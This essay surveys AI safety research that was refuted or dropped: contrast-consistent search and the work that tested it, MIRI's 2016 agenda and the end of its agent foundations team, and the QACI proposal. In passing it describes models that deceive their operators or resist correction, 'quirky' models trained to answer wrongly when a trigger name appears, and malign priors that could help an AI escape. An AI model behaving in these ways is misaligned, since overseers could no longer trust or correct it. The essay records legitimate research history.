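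A company can withdraw a model from general use and still let researchers use it. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users of its Codex models three days' notice of their removal, then said it would keep supporting researchers' access. *Researchers and writers can apply for proxy access* describes how AI safety researchers could apply to use one of them, code-davinci-002, through an intermediary. Watkins asked for similar access to GPT-3 and its embeddings. In *Request*, a later post on OpenAI's user forum, somebody proposed that the company publish the weights of text-davinci-003, since the model no longer had any commercial use.

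OpenAI still retires models regularly. A July 2026 notice in its *Deprecations* gives users of some audio models six months' notice. That is enough time for a business to switch to another model, but a researcher with an unexplained result can only collect more data. Interviews with AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggest that limited access prevents some projects and strongly influences which research agendas people choose.

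### What transcripts and open models can replace

Watkins published files that typically contain 250 completions of each prompt, often with controls, and made screen recordings of the best-known outputs. He also generated over 6,000 pages of simulated interviews with " Leilan". The files are good evidence that the outputs were real, and readers can count the outputs themselves. For example, 75 answers of "Satan" out of 250 is 30%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

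That margin applies only to the exact prompt Watkins used. He had noticed that swapping single for double quotation marks could change the output entirely, so slightly different wording might have given a different result. The files can be used to check this only if he happened to try that wording. He also chose which prompts to pursue, often because an earlier output had been striking, and some of his screenshots are lost.

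Open models are better for studying causes because researchers can inspect and change their embeddings. Watkins and Joseph Bloom, the former TransformerLens maintainer, trained probes on GPT-J's embeddings that identified a token's first letter with over 97% accuracy. But " petertodd" doesn't seem to have the same associations in GPT-J, and its nearest tokens there are innocuous. Watkins thought GPT-J and GPT-2 had too few layers to show the phenomenon reliably.

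Size may not be the only obstacle. A model's embeddings start out as random numbers, and an undertrained token's embedding stays closer to its starting values than other embeddings do. If Watkins was right that " petertodd" landed on a meaningful direction by chance, a new model of GPT-3's size with the same vocabulary would probably put the token somewhere else.

Researchers can still test the general idea. Land and Bartolo published lists of undertrained tokens for many open models, and in January 2025 a LessWrong post reported anomalous tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1, two far more capable models with public weights. Researchers could run Watkins's prompts on such tokens, with ordinary names as controls, to check whether any has stable associations. If one did, they could examine its embedding.

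## Contrast-consistent search: a finding followed up and then set aside

In December 2022, Collin Burns of the University of California, Berkeley, and three colleagues described contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement is true, without training on any correct answers. They tried it on six models with public weights, so anyone with a large enough computer could test the finding, unlike Watkins's GPT-3 experiments, which nobody can rerun. Other researchers began checking it within weeks, and a Google DeepMind team refuted its main claim a year later.

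### Why a probe without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that a model's answers don't always match what it has learned. A model trained to imitate people will repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may learn to make errors that the raters can't spot. A year earlier, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu had given the name "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) to the general problem of finding out what an AI system knows even when its answers can't be trusted.

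The usual approach is to collect statements that people know to be true or false and train a probe on the labelled activations. This doesn't work for questions that no person can answer. The probe may also learn what people would call true instead of what is true, because the two match in the labelled examples. Burns wrote in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits* that he hoped methods without labels would scale better and might recover beliefs that go beyond human knowledge.

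### How the method works

CCS relies on a property that truth must have: a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has five steps:

1. Turn each yes-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the biggest difference within each pair would be the final word.
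4. Train one linear probe on both sets. It turns an activation into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the statement is true.
5. To answer a question, average the probability of "Yes" and one minus the probability of "No". If the result is above 0.5, the answer is yes.

Writing *p*⁺ for the probe's output on the "Yes" statement and *p*⁻ for its output on the "No" statement, training minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs:

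*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always output 0.5 would minimize it, so the second term is designed to be smallest when one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. A probe that output 0.5 for both would have a loss of 0.25. The first probe's answer is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, which means yes.

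If the two outputs were swapped, the loss would still be 0.05, but the answer would be 0.15, indicating that cats are not mammals. The loss therefore can't distinguish a probe that gets everything right from one that gets everything wrong. Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading of the probe scored better on the test questions. They also described a way to choose the reading without labels, in principle.

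### What Burns and colleagues found

They used ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions, and compared CCS with simply asking each model. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the models' direct answers so that each model chose the two options equally often. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Asking the model | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
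|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The average excludes the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. T5 accounts for more than half of the four-point gain. On GPT-J, the model in the table most like today's chatbots, CCS was right only 62% of the time. However, CCS was less sensitive to prompt wording, with about half the variation in accuracy.

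The most striking result came from prompts that opened with a list of wrongly answered questions. These cut UnifiedQA's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy stayed at about 83%. Burns and colleagues took this as early evidence that a probe can find the right answer when the model gives the wrong one. They noted, though, that opening with correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. They didn't test CCS on a model that was actively lying because they knew of no suitable test.

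### Twenty directions

In March 2023, Fabien Roger published a reanalysis, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He had found major bugs in the original code, so he ran his experiments on a corrected version. Some of his results supported the method. A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate probes trained on each, which suggests that CCS finds something the datasets share.

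He also found that random, untrained probes averaged about 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, partly because choosing the better of two readings always lifts the score above 50%. One of the paper's authors replied that CCS still did much better. Going from 75% to 95%, for example, cuts the error rate from 25% to 5%.

The most serious problem was the number of truth-like directions. Burns had suggested that a model would represent only a few, so a researcher could find them all and work out which one held the model's beliefs. Roger ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new probe's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. After 20 rounds, accuracy had fallen only slightly. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. Since mixtures of good directions were often good too, he estimated that identifying the right one would take at least 20 further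 yes-or-no facts about it.

The author who replied said the team had never claimed its direction was unique. If the 20 probes sorted statements into true and false in much the same way, he would count them as equivalent. That defence works for questions whose answers people can check, but the ELK problem concerns cases where two probes disagree and nobody knows which is right.

Roger also found that the probes often had a high loss on new questions. A probe that outputs 0.4 for every statement has a loss of (0.4 − 0.6)² + 0.4² = 0.2, and CCS sometimes did worse than that. It often rated "Yes" and "No" as both true or both false, so its outputs were not reliable as probabilities, even though combining the two ratings still gave the correct answer.

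### The banana and the shed

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (December 2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that a probe can reach as low a loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions as by tracking truth. For example, a probe could output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when a question has more than five words, and the reverse when it doesn't. The loss for a long question is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + 0² = 0, and it is also 0 for a short one. That is lower than the 0.05 in the cat example, though the probe's answers depend only on length.

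The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them, and a linear probe may be unable to represent some of them. The team therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. In one, the team randomly added the word "Banana" to the end of half the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy at telling good reviews from bad fell to 50%, the same as guessing. In many of the 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values, CCS sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

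The normalisation in step 3 doesn't prevent this. It removes the difference between "positive" and "negative" as final words, but the probe was responding to a combination of the final word and the added one. Removing all combinations wouldn't solve the problem, because whether "it is positive" is true of a review also depends on a combination of the final word and the reviewer's opinion, so the information about truth would be removed too.

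Real text doesn't end in "Banana" or "Shed", and the team's other tests were more realistic:

- **A stated opinion.** Each prompt said that an expert called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, at random. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's. With a model trained to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat her view several times to get a similarly clear result.
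- **An implied opinion.** The prompts showed Alice sorting texts by topic and always giving the wrong answer for companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes went on to give her wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics.
- **A change of wording.** On questions about common misconceptions, accuracy improved when the prompt asked for literal answers. A probe that had found the model's knowledge shouldn't be affected by this.

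The team admitted that in the first of these tests, the probes might have been detecting only whether the word "positive" appeared twice, rather than tracking Alice's beliefs. In either case, they would not have been tracking truth.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most and ignores logical consistency. The two methods agreed much more often than independent methods with the same accuracy would. Burns and colleagues had already reported that PCA on the differences within pairs reached 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. So CCS's accuracy probably came mostly from the pairs of statements, and very little of it from the loss that gave the method its name.

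The team expected later methods to have similar trouble, even if those methods required more than consistency under negation. To predict text from the internet, a model needs to represent what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. This argument is conceptual, and the experiments support it only for the methods they tested.

### EleutherAI's attempt to improve it

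EleutherAI, the open research group that trained GPT-J, began a follow-up in spring 2023, months before the DeepMind paper. It released a software library called elk and looked for a method with steadier results than CCS, which could vary a great deal between runs.

The work on VINC-S began by explaining why PCA worked so well. Let *A* be the probe's score for a statement and *B* its score for the negation. Then Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*). Directions where *A* − *B* varies a lot therefore tend to be ones where *B* falls when *A* rises, which is roughly what consistency requires. The team added a second requirement, that a statement should get the same score however it is worded, and later the option of using some labels. The resulting method has an exact solution, so it doesn't need repeated training runs.

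To test such methods, researchers needed a model that gave wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) supplied 12 datasets and models trained to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt but answer truthfully when the name was "Alice". Researchers can train a probe on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, then test it on hard questions with "Bob".

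The measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over all layers, the best settings of VINC-S scored 0.648. Taking the difference between the average activations of true and false statements scored 0.63, and the earlier PCA method scored 0.611. The term for consistency under negation, the idea at the centre of CCS, made results worse in this comparison. One limitation is that the probes read the activations at the answer, a position the models' special training hadn't covered.

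In a closing note, EleutherAI called the experimental side of the project "largely unsuccessful" but published the method and results anyway. It still thought the requirement about wording might be worth retrying on more capable models. Few of the earlier projects left such a clear statement of what had failed.

Probes that use labels did better on the quirky models. The best method was an ordinary classifier trained on labelled pairs of statements, which recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful prompts. It took the use of pairs from CCS but, unlike CCS, required labels.

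### When the work stopped

The end of EleutherAI's project is hard to date. piwheels' *eleuther-elk* (2023) lists two releases of the package, in March and July 2023, and none after that. An ecosyste.ms record from late April 2024 shows a change to the quirky models' code two weeks earlier, so that part was active for longer. The project's web page, EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describes the team as "currently" building on CCS, so a visitor could easily think the work is ongoing.

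The library lasted longer than its release dates suggest. The *Journal of Open Source Software* received it in December 2023 and published it 22 months later under a new name, *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025). The paper has 17 authors, who thank EleutherAI, the MATS programme and the Long-Term Future Fund for their support. Another group, Cadenza Labs, now hosts the code. Publication doesn't mean that anyone will repair the code, but it gives later researchers a named version to cite and a contact.

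By then the library's purpose had also changed. Laurito and colleagues cite the DeepMind paper as one motivation and present the library partly as a place to compare probes trained with and without labels. Researchers can use it to test whether a new method does better than CCS.

### Repairs and replacements

Walter Laurito had already worked on the banana problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which he wrote with others, proposed sorting the pairs into clusters by their activations and normalising each cluster separately. If the "Banana" prompts form one cluster and the "Shed" prompts another, the added word is the same throughout each cluster, so it can no longer separate one review from another. The method works only if the distracting feature shows up as clusters, and a researcher who doesn't know what the feature is may not notice when it doesn't.

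Others have continued to work on the mathematics. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports that CCS doesn't reliably reach a good solution on every dataset and reformulates it as a problem with an exact solution, as EleutherAI had done with PCA. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) builds on CCS to measure how robust a model's latent knowledge is.

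The more important successor works differently. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The researchers can then train the model on those labels. Like CCS, it replaces human answers with consistency, but it uses the model's predictions, not a direction in its activations. It did much better than CCS on all three tests:

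| Task | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful reply | 53.0% | 68.0% |

The CCS figures are the best from any layer and either reading of the probe, so if anything the comparison favours CCS. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues on Anthropic's website, also reports that a chat assistant trained this way outperformed a similar one trained with human supervision. Burns co-wrote the paper, so he was still working on the problem more than two years after CCS.

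### Was it refuted?

Roger also returned to the subject as last author of *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). The team tested CCS alongside a range of newer methods and argued that the usual test data are too easy, because real data may contain features more prominent than truth, far more examples of one kind than another, or questions with no definite answer.

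Some of their distractions occur naturally. On a set of political statements, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. On a mixture of maths problems and political opinions, many were at least as confident about the opinions as about the maths. Uneven data should be especially bad for CCS, because step 3 makes it hard for the probe to answer "no" to most questions. Most of the methods coped well with uneven sets of maths problems, but they did badly at spotting malicious computer commands even when the data were balanced, partly because they responded to the length of the answer.

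No tested method did reliably well. The tests left out ICM but included a prompting method that uses much less compute and often produces labels about as accurate as ICM's. Canavan and colleagues warned that such failures could go unnoticed, because people most need these methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

The 2022 paper's central claim, that a probe can find truth by searching for a logical structure that few other features in a model share, has been refuted. The observation that activations often contain better answers than the model gives has held up, and the quirky models provide better evidence for it than the original misleading prompts did. Researchers now use the pairs of statements to train probes with labels, and methods like ICM have adopted the idea of using consistency in place of human answers.

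Probes trained on labeled examples are more practical for now where people can supply good labels, as in the Google DeepMind tests on harmful requests, which also produced evidence against sparse autoencoders. These probes don't solve the problem CCS was meant to solve, because people can't label things that a model knows and they don't. Farquhar and colleagues thought it was unclear which of the two approaches would be harder.

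Researchers who stopped using CCS had tested it first, and most of them published what they found. Lack of funding doesn't explain why they stopped. Burns had an Open Philanthropy fellowship, and several groups took up the method within a year, some of them on the same short grants as the other small teams. The work didn't depend on one person either, because the method was simple, the models were open and Roger could correct the code himself.

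## MIRI: two research programmes that ended

Researchers dropped contrast-consistent search because of their own test results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that has worked on alignment since the early 2000s, ended two research programmes for less clear-cut reasons, and it was not short of money either time. It announced the first in July 2016 and had mostly stopped work on it within about a year. The second, agent foundations, lasted about a decade before MIRI closed the team in June 2024.

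### Eight problems

Before 2016 MIRI worked mainly on agent foundations, a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about. The 2016 agenda was partly a hedge in case advanced AI arrived fairly soon and grew out of existing machine learning. According to *New paper*, MIRI's post announcing the agenda, it would take "about half of our time". Jessica Taylor led the agenda. She, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, who then made up half of the research team, were to spend most of their time on it.

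*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) sets out eight problems. The first three involve keeping a person in the loop, and the rest are about making a system safer when it acts alone.

| Problem | What the system should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Notice when its training doesn't settle a case, and ask | It has seen Soviet tanks only in sunshine and American ones only under cloud |
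| Robust human imitation | Do what a trusted person would do after some thought | Answering questions as a particular person would |
| Informed oversight | Act in ways a supervisor can check | A program that writes novels may have plagiarised them |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Change the world, not just its sensor readings | Putting a sandwich in a room, not a photograph of one in front of the camera |
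| Conservative concepts | Keep to normal examples of a thing | Making an average screwdriver, not a minute one |
| Impact measures | Avoid large side effects | Building a house without tearing down others for materials |
| Mild optimisation | Stop when the job is done well enough | Making 1,000 paperclips without using every resource to recheck the count |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Have no reason to deceive its operators or resist correction | Leaving its off switch alone |

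### Mild optimisation and the quantilizer

One way to stop a system from pursuing a goal to extremes is to let it accept the first plan that is good enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested this but acknowledged a flaw. If someone asks for at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success, the first plan the system considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which would easily meet that requirement.

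Taylor had proposed an alternative in 2015, the quantilizer. It needs a base distribution, which is a way of drawing ordinary actions at random, such as the plans a person might come up with. It then works in three steps:

1. Rank the possible plans by their chance of success.
2. Keep the best fraction *q* of them, say 1%, as measured by the base distribution.
3. Pick one of those at random, with the same relative odds as in the base distribution.

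Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary plans, all equally likely, with chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One of them would cause a disaster, and it happens to be the plan most likely to succeed. The rules then compare as follows:

| Rule | Average chance of success | Chance of choosing the disastrous plan |
|---|---|---|
| Any ordinary plan at random | 50% | 0.01% |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 10% | 95% | 0.1% |
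| Quantilizer, *q* = 1% | 99.5% | 1% |
| Always the best plan | about 100% | 100% |

A quantilizer chooses any plan at most 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution would. So if a plan drawn from the base distribution has expected harm *C*, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most *C*/*q*, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. If harm is distributed among the plans in the worst possible way, quantilizing gives the best available trade-off between success and harm.

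The main weakness is the base distribution. It has to be safe to draw from at random, yet its best 1% has to be good enough to do the job. Suppose only one ordinary plan in a million would cure a certain disease. With *q* at 1%, the quantilizer would pick at random from the best 10,000 of every million plans, only one of which works, so it would fail 99.99% of the time. To succeed reliably, it would need a *q* of about one in a million, which would raise the limit on harm to a million times the ordinary level. The method therefore suits tasks that people already manage some of the time.

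Taylor and colleagues also suggested building simple video games with deliberate glitches and looking for training methods that produce high scores without exploiting the glitches. Researchers could have run this experiment at the time.

### Impact measures

Mild optimisation limits how hard a system tries, while an impact measure limits how much the system changes its surroundings. An impact measure alone does not ensure mild optimisation, because a system might put enormous effort into having a small effect, for instance by making sure that bystanders never notice it.

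Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had proposed a way to measure impact in 2015. The designers choose a "null policy", ∅, such as doing nothing, and a short list of features, *V*, that summarises the state of the world. The system predicts *V* under its own plan *π* and under the null policy, and pays a penalty for the difference:

score = *R*(*π*) − *λ* · *d*(*V*π, *V*∅)

*R* is the reward for the task, *d* is the distance between the two predictions and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. When the outcomes are uncertain, *d* compares two probability distributions. One option is the earth mover's distance, which treats each distribution as a pile of soil and measures the least work needed to reshape one into the other.

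Suppose the task is to build a house for a homeless family, and *V* records whether the new house exists, whether the family lives in it and whether the neighbour's house is still standing. If the system does nothing, the answers are no, no and yes. Buying materials, building the house and letting the family move in changes two of them. Tearing down the neighbour's house for materials instead changes all three, so the penalty works as intended there. But building the house and locking the family out changes only one, so it gets the lowest penalty of the three plans.

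Taylor and colleagues suggested fixing this by leaving out effects caused by achieving the goal. The measure could then ignore the family moving in, which is a consequence of finishing the house, but would still count the neighbour's loss, which is not. They admitted that this distinction is imperfect. If the house later collapsed because of a bad design, the measure would ignore that too, since it is also a consequence of finishing the house. It would still count the money spent on materials, though nobody minds that. They thought the system would have to ask its operator about some effects.

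### How work on the agenda stopped

By April 2017, MIRI expected little public progress on these problems. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, Nate Soares, who set its strategy, scored progress in each research area from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). Most of the new agenda fell into two areas, error tolerance and value specification. For 2016 he had predicted 3 for both, and MIRI judged the results to be 1 and 2. For 2017 he predicted 1 for both.

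Those scores are weaker evidence than they look. They counted only public results, and MIRI was about to spend much of its time on exploratory research that it would not publish. Soares's forecasts could also be far off. For 2016, he had predicted a 1 for another area, how a system can reason about a more intelligent successor, and it earned a 4.

Taylor explained her decision in a personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (AAMLS stands for "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems"), which was online by October 2017. She thought progress had been slow mainly because the problems were very difficult. She had picked them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, whereas the agent foundations problems had come with a strong intuition that a solution existed. For some of the AAMLS problems, it wasn't clear what would count as a solution. She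 doubted, for example, that anyone could state the problem of environmental goals mathematically. She also preferred theory to experiments, and theory alone turned out not to be enough for these problems.

Taylor had been officially in charge but, by her own account, "mostly did other things". Around September 2016, about two months after the announcement, she was working on logical induction, a result in agent foundations. Later she tried to work out why Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed, and then worked on whether an idealised method of prediction could be trusted. She thought this was a better use of her time, though it made "the official story somewhat misleading". The agenda's most concrete line of work, on ambiguity identification, seemed to her a dead end, though she wasn't highly confident of that.

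MIRI gave its own account over a year later in *2017 in Review* (2018), writing that it had reduced its focus on the agenda because the work had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other research. It said the researchers on the agenda had moved on to other projects "on good terms", but didn't name them or give their reasons. Their departure was the biggest cause of MIRI's underspending in 2017, when it spent just under $2.1 million against an estimate of $2.25 million.

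The departures don't explain much on their own. MIRI had its best fundraising year to date in 2017, raising $5.85 million, more than two and a half times the 2016 figure. It also hired at least five research staff, so it could probably have put new people on the agenda. Instead it chose new lines of research that relied on programming and experiments, and found them much easier to hire for. Taylor's statement also suggests that the agenda had lost most of her attention while she was still leading it, but doesn't cover how LaVictoire and Critch spent their time.

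The agenda still depended heavily on one person. Taylor came up with the list of problems after talking to colleagues, and wrote most of the paper. When she found other questions more promising, nobody else took the lead. The agenda had a truck factor of 1, although Taylor had only changed topics.

*2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), an outside review, reported that MIRI's published work after 2016 was still mostly agent foundations, although the reviewer had expected a real turn towards machine learning. MIRI wrote that it still went back to the 2016 problems regularly, but it was keeping many of its results private by then, so outsiders can't tell how much came of that work.

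### Where the eight problems went

Researchers outside MIRI were already working on several of the problems. Christiano had supplied many of the initial ideas, and had a particularly strong influence on informed oversight and human imitation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain, discussed some of the same problems, including side effects, with more attention to existing systems. In 2017, researchers could work on these problems without MIRI's permission or code.

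*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gives a rough idea of what survived eight years later:

- **Informed oversight** did best. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others work on versions of it, including having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.
- **Averting instrumental incentives** continues as research on corrigibility, meaning AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. The review estimates that between one and ten people work on it.
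- **Ambiguity identification** has a looser relative in methods that flag when a model's internal workings differ from normal.
- **Mild optimisation** has its own entry, which names Taylor alongside Jobst Heitzig and Simon Fischer. Its 2024 outputs include designs for agents that try to meet a set of targets instead of maximising a score. The compilers could find neither a headcount nor a funder.
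- **Impact measures** and **conservative concepts** have no entry of their own, though a list of agendas can miss individual papers.

Oversight probably did best because AI companies ran into the problem in their own work. A company that trains a chatbot on human ratings soon needs to know what happens when the raters can't judge the answers. Few people building chatbots in those years had as much need to measure side effects, since their systems mostly produced text for someone to read.

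Of the ideas in this section, quantilizers and impact measures come closest to being orphaned, but they are more unfinished proposals than abandoned findings. Each has a flaw that Taylor and colleagues described at the start. Anyone who wants to work on them can start with the 2016 paper, which Taylor still recommended to newcomers after she had stopped working on it.

### The end of the agent foundations team

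Agent foundations had a much better record. Its best-known result, logical induction, is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. MIRI gave the area that included it the top score for progress in 2016. In 2017 one of its researchers, Scott Garrabrant, regrouped the programme into four areas:

- Decision theory asks how an agent should choose when it is part of the world it acts on.
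- Embedded world-models concern how such an agent can represent a world that contains the agent itself.
- Robust delegation asks how an agent can hand a task to another, possibly smarter one and trust the result. MIRI came to count most of the 2016 agenda under this heading.
- Subsystem alignment deals with the risk that a system contains parts that pursue goals of their own.

Outsiders found it hard to judge the quality of this work. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, organised an extensive review of five of the papers and results that MIRI considered its best, all from agent foundations. It then gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about the research.

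MIRI's leaders later lost confidence that any such theory would be ready in time. They had already scaled back their ambitions for alignment research in 2021–2022. According to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then impressed some of the team more than they had expected and made them more pessimistic. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the resulting strategy, whose top priority was to persuade the public and governments to halt development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

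MIRI announced the end of the team that June in its next newsletter, which it also posted on LessWrong as *MIRI updates*. Garrabrant and his colleagues would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leadership had considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it raise its own money while MIRI handled the administration, but decided against both.

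A reader asked why MIRI would want a halt to AI development but not sponsor the research that a halt was supposed to make time for. The objection is fair, because the case against agent foundations was that time was short, and a halt would provide more. A MIRI staff member replied that the leadership didn't have enough hope in this research to keep supporting it, though he was glad that it existed. He added that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and was open to more. The disagreement is therefore partly about the value of the theory itself.

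Lack of money doesn't explain the decision. *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) projects reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 and was planning to hire for its communications and policy teams. It could have afforded to keep a few theorists, though this would have meant fewer of those hires or smaller reserves.

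The explanation is simpler than for the 2016 agenda. The researchers left because the institute changed its strategy and they wanted to continue the work. MIRI's leaders hadn't found a mistake in the theory, and nobody had replaced it with something better.

### After MIRI

Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August 2024 that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and hadn't yet secured funding. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the closure, and then on grant applications and job searches. He set up a page where people could pay for his research directly, though he didn't expect it to become his main income.

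Some outsiders tried to find the team a new organisation. One commenter on the announcement had drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision, but changed their mind after talking to the researchers. They concluded that the group would be healthier in an organisation that believed in the work, where it could raise its own money and set its own agenda. The commenter had been advising the researchers for some weeks and expected an arrangement to work for most of them, probably starting with an umbrella organisation for individuals. The group had not yet agreed on a leader or a shared agenda.

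Researchers still work on several of the team's questions. By the end of 2024, the annual review listed Sam Eisenstat, whom MIRI had hired in 2017, alongside John Wentworth, who studies whether different minds divide the world into the same concepts. Wentworth's question is close to the old problem of embedded world-models. Vincent Conitzer, Caspar Oesterheld and others work on decision theory for AI systems. Their 2024 projects included a set of questions that test how language models reason about Newcomb-like problems, in which someone else has already predicted the agent's choice. Other theorists continue parts of the programme alone or in very small groups, on small grants.

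## Theory agendas on small grants and the collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Tamsin Leake's and Vanessa Kosoy's theory agendas are both in the spirit of MIRI's agent foundations work, and in 2023 and 2024 both relied on a few people and small grants. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda has since gained funders. Leake's agenda, question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI, pronounced "quashy"), has dropped out of view, apparently without anyone announcing that it had ended. Other small teams had lost funding suddenly in November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed.

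### What QACI proposes

Leake started Orthogonal, a European nonprofit, in 2023 to work mainly on QACI, its best candidate for a mathematical goal that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it. Orthogonal also planned to design an AI that would pursue any formal goal it was given.

The goal is defined as whatever a trusted person would ask for if they had as long as they liked to think about it. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, turned this into a formula that works roughly as follows:

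1. The person stores a large, unique file, the question file, on a computer. Later they can write an answer file.
2. The formula considers possible descriptions of the universe and looks for two programs. One reads the question file out of the state of the world, and the other puts a different file of the same length in its place. Simple, fast programs count for more.
3. The second program swaps in a new question, and the formula follows the altered world forward in time.
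4. In that future, the formula looks for an answer with the right signature, a code calculated from the question and the answer together. Stray text is very unlikely to have it.
5. The first question amounts to "return a good scoring of actions". The formula reads the answer as mathematics that gives each action open to the AI a score from 0 to 1.

The real person never sees these questions, so the AI has to work out what they would have replied. The signature alone is 2³¹ bits long, about 270 megabytes, and Leake and Persson thought that if this wasn't enough, the scheme must be fundamentally flawed.

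The reply can contain another question, so the imagined person can pass notes to a fresh copy of themselves. If each interval lasted a day, a thousand rounds would give them nearly three years of work. Leake compared this to sending messages to your past self at one fixed moment, and pointed out that someone living before the industrial revolution could have understood this part of the idea because it involves no AI.

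No AI could calculate the person's reply exactly, so it would have to weigh several guesses. Suppose it estimates a 40% chance that the person would give plan A a score of 1 and a 60% chance that they would give it 0, while plan B would get 0.8 either way. If the AI acted only on the most likely reply, a small change in those odds could change which plan it chose. Leake wanted it to average over all the possible replies before choosing. Plan A then scores 0.4 and plan B 0.8, so it chooses B.

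### Objections to QACI

People often object to QACI that nobody could run the simulations it describes. *The formal goal is a pointer* answers that a formal goal only has to identify someone's values unambiguously. The formula doesn't need to contain those values or be practical to compute, because a very capable AI would build a good model of them anyway. This reply is reasonable if Orthogonal can carry out the second half of its plan, which is to build an AI that reliably pursues any goal it is given, but that problem is also unsolved.

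Another reader wanted to see the approach tried on something easier, such as making an AI maximise the amount of diamond in the world. Orthogonal replied that this would be harder. The designers would have to define diamond in a way that still made sense if the AI's understanding of physics changed, whereas QACI only has to locate files causally connected to a person. The drawback is that this person gets a great deal of power.

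Leake was more worried about the list of hypotheses an AI would draw on. Theorists usually weight hypotheses by simplicity, so a short program describing the world counts for more than a long one. Some short programs might describe worlds containing agents with their own aims, who could shape the AI's predictions to manipulate its user or help it escape. Theorists call such a set of starting weights "malign".

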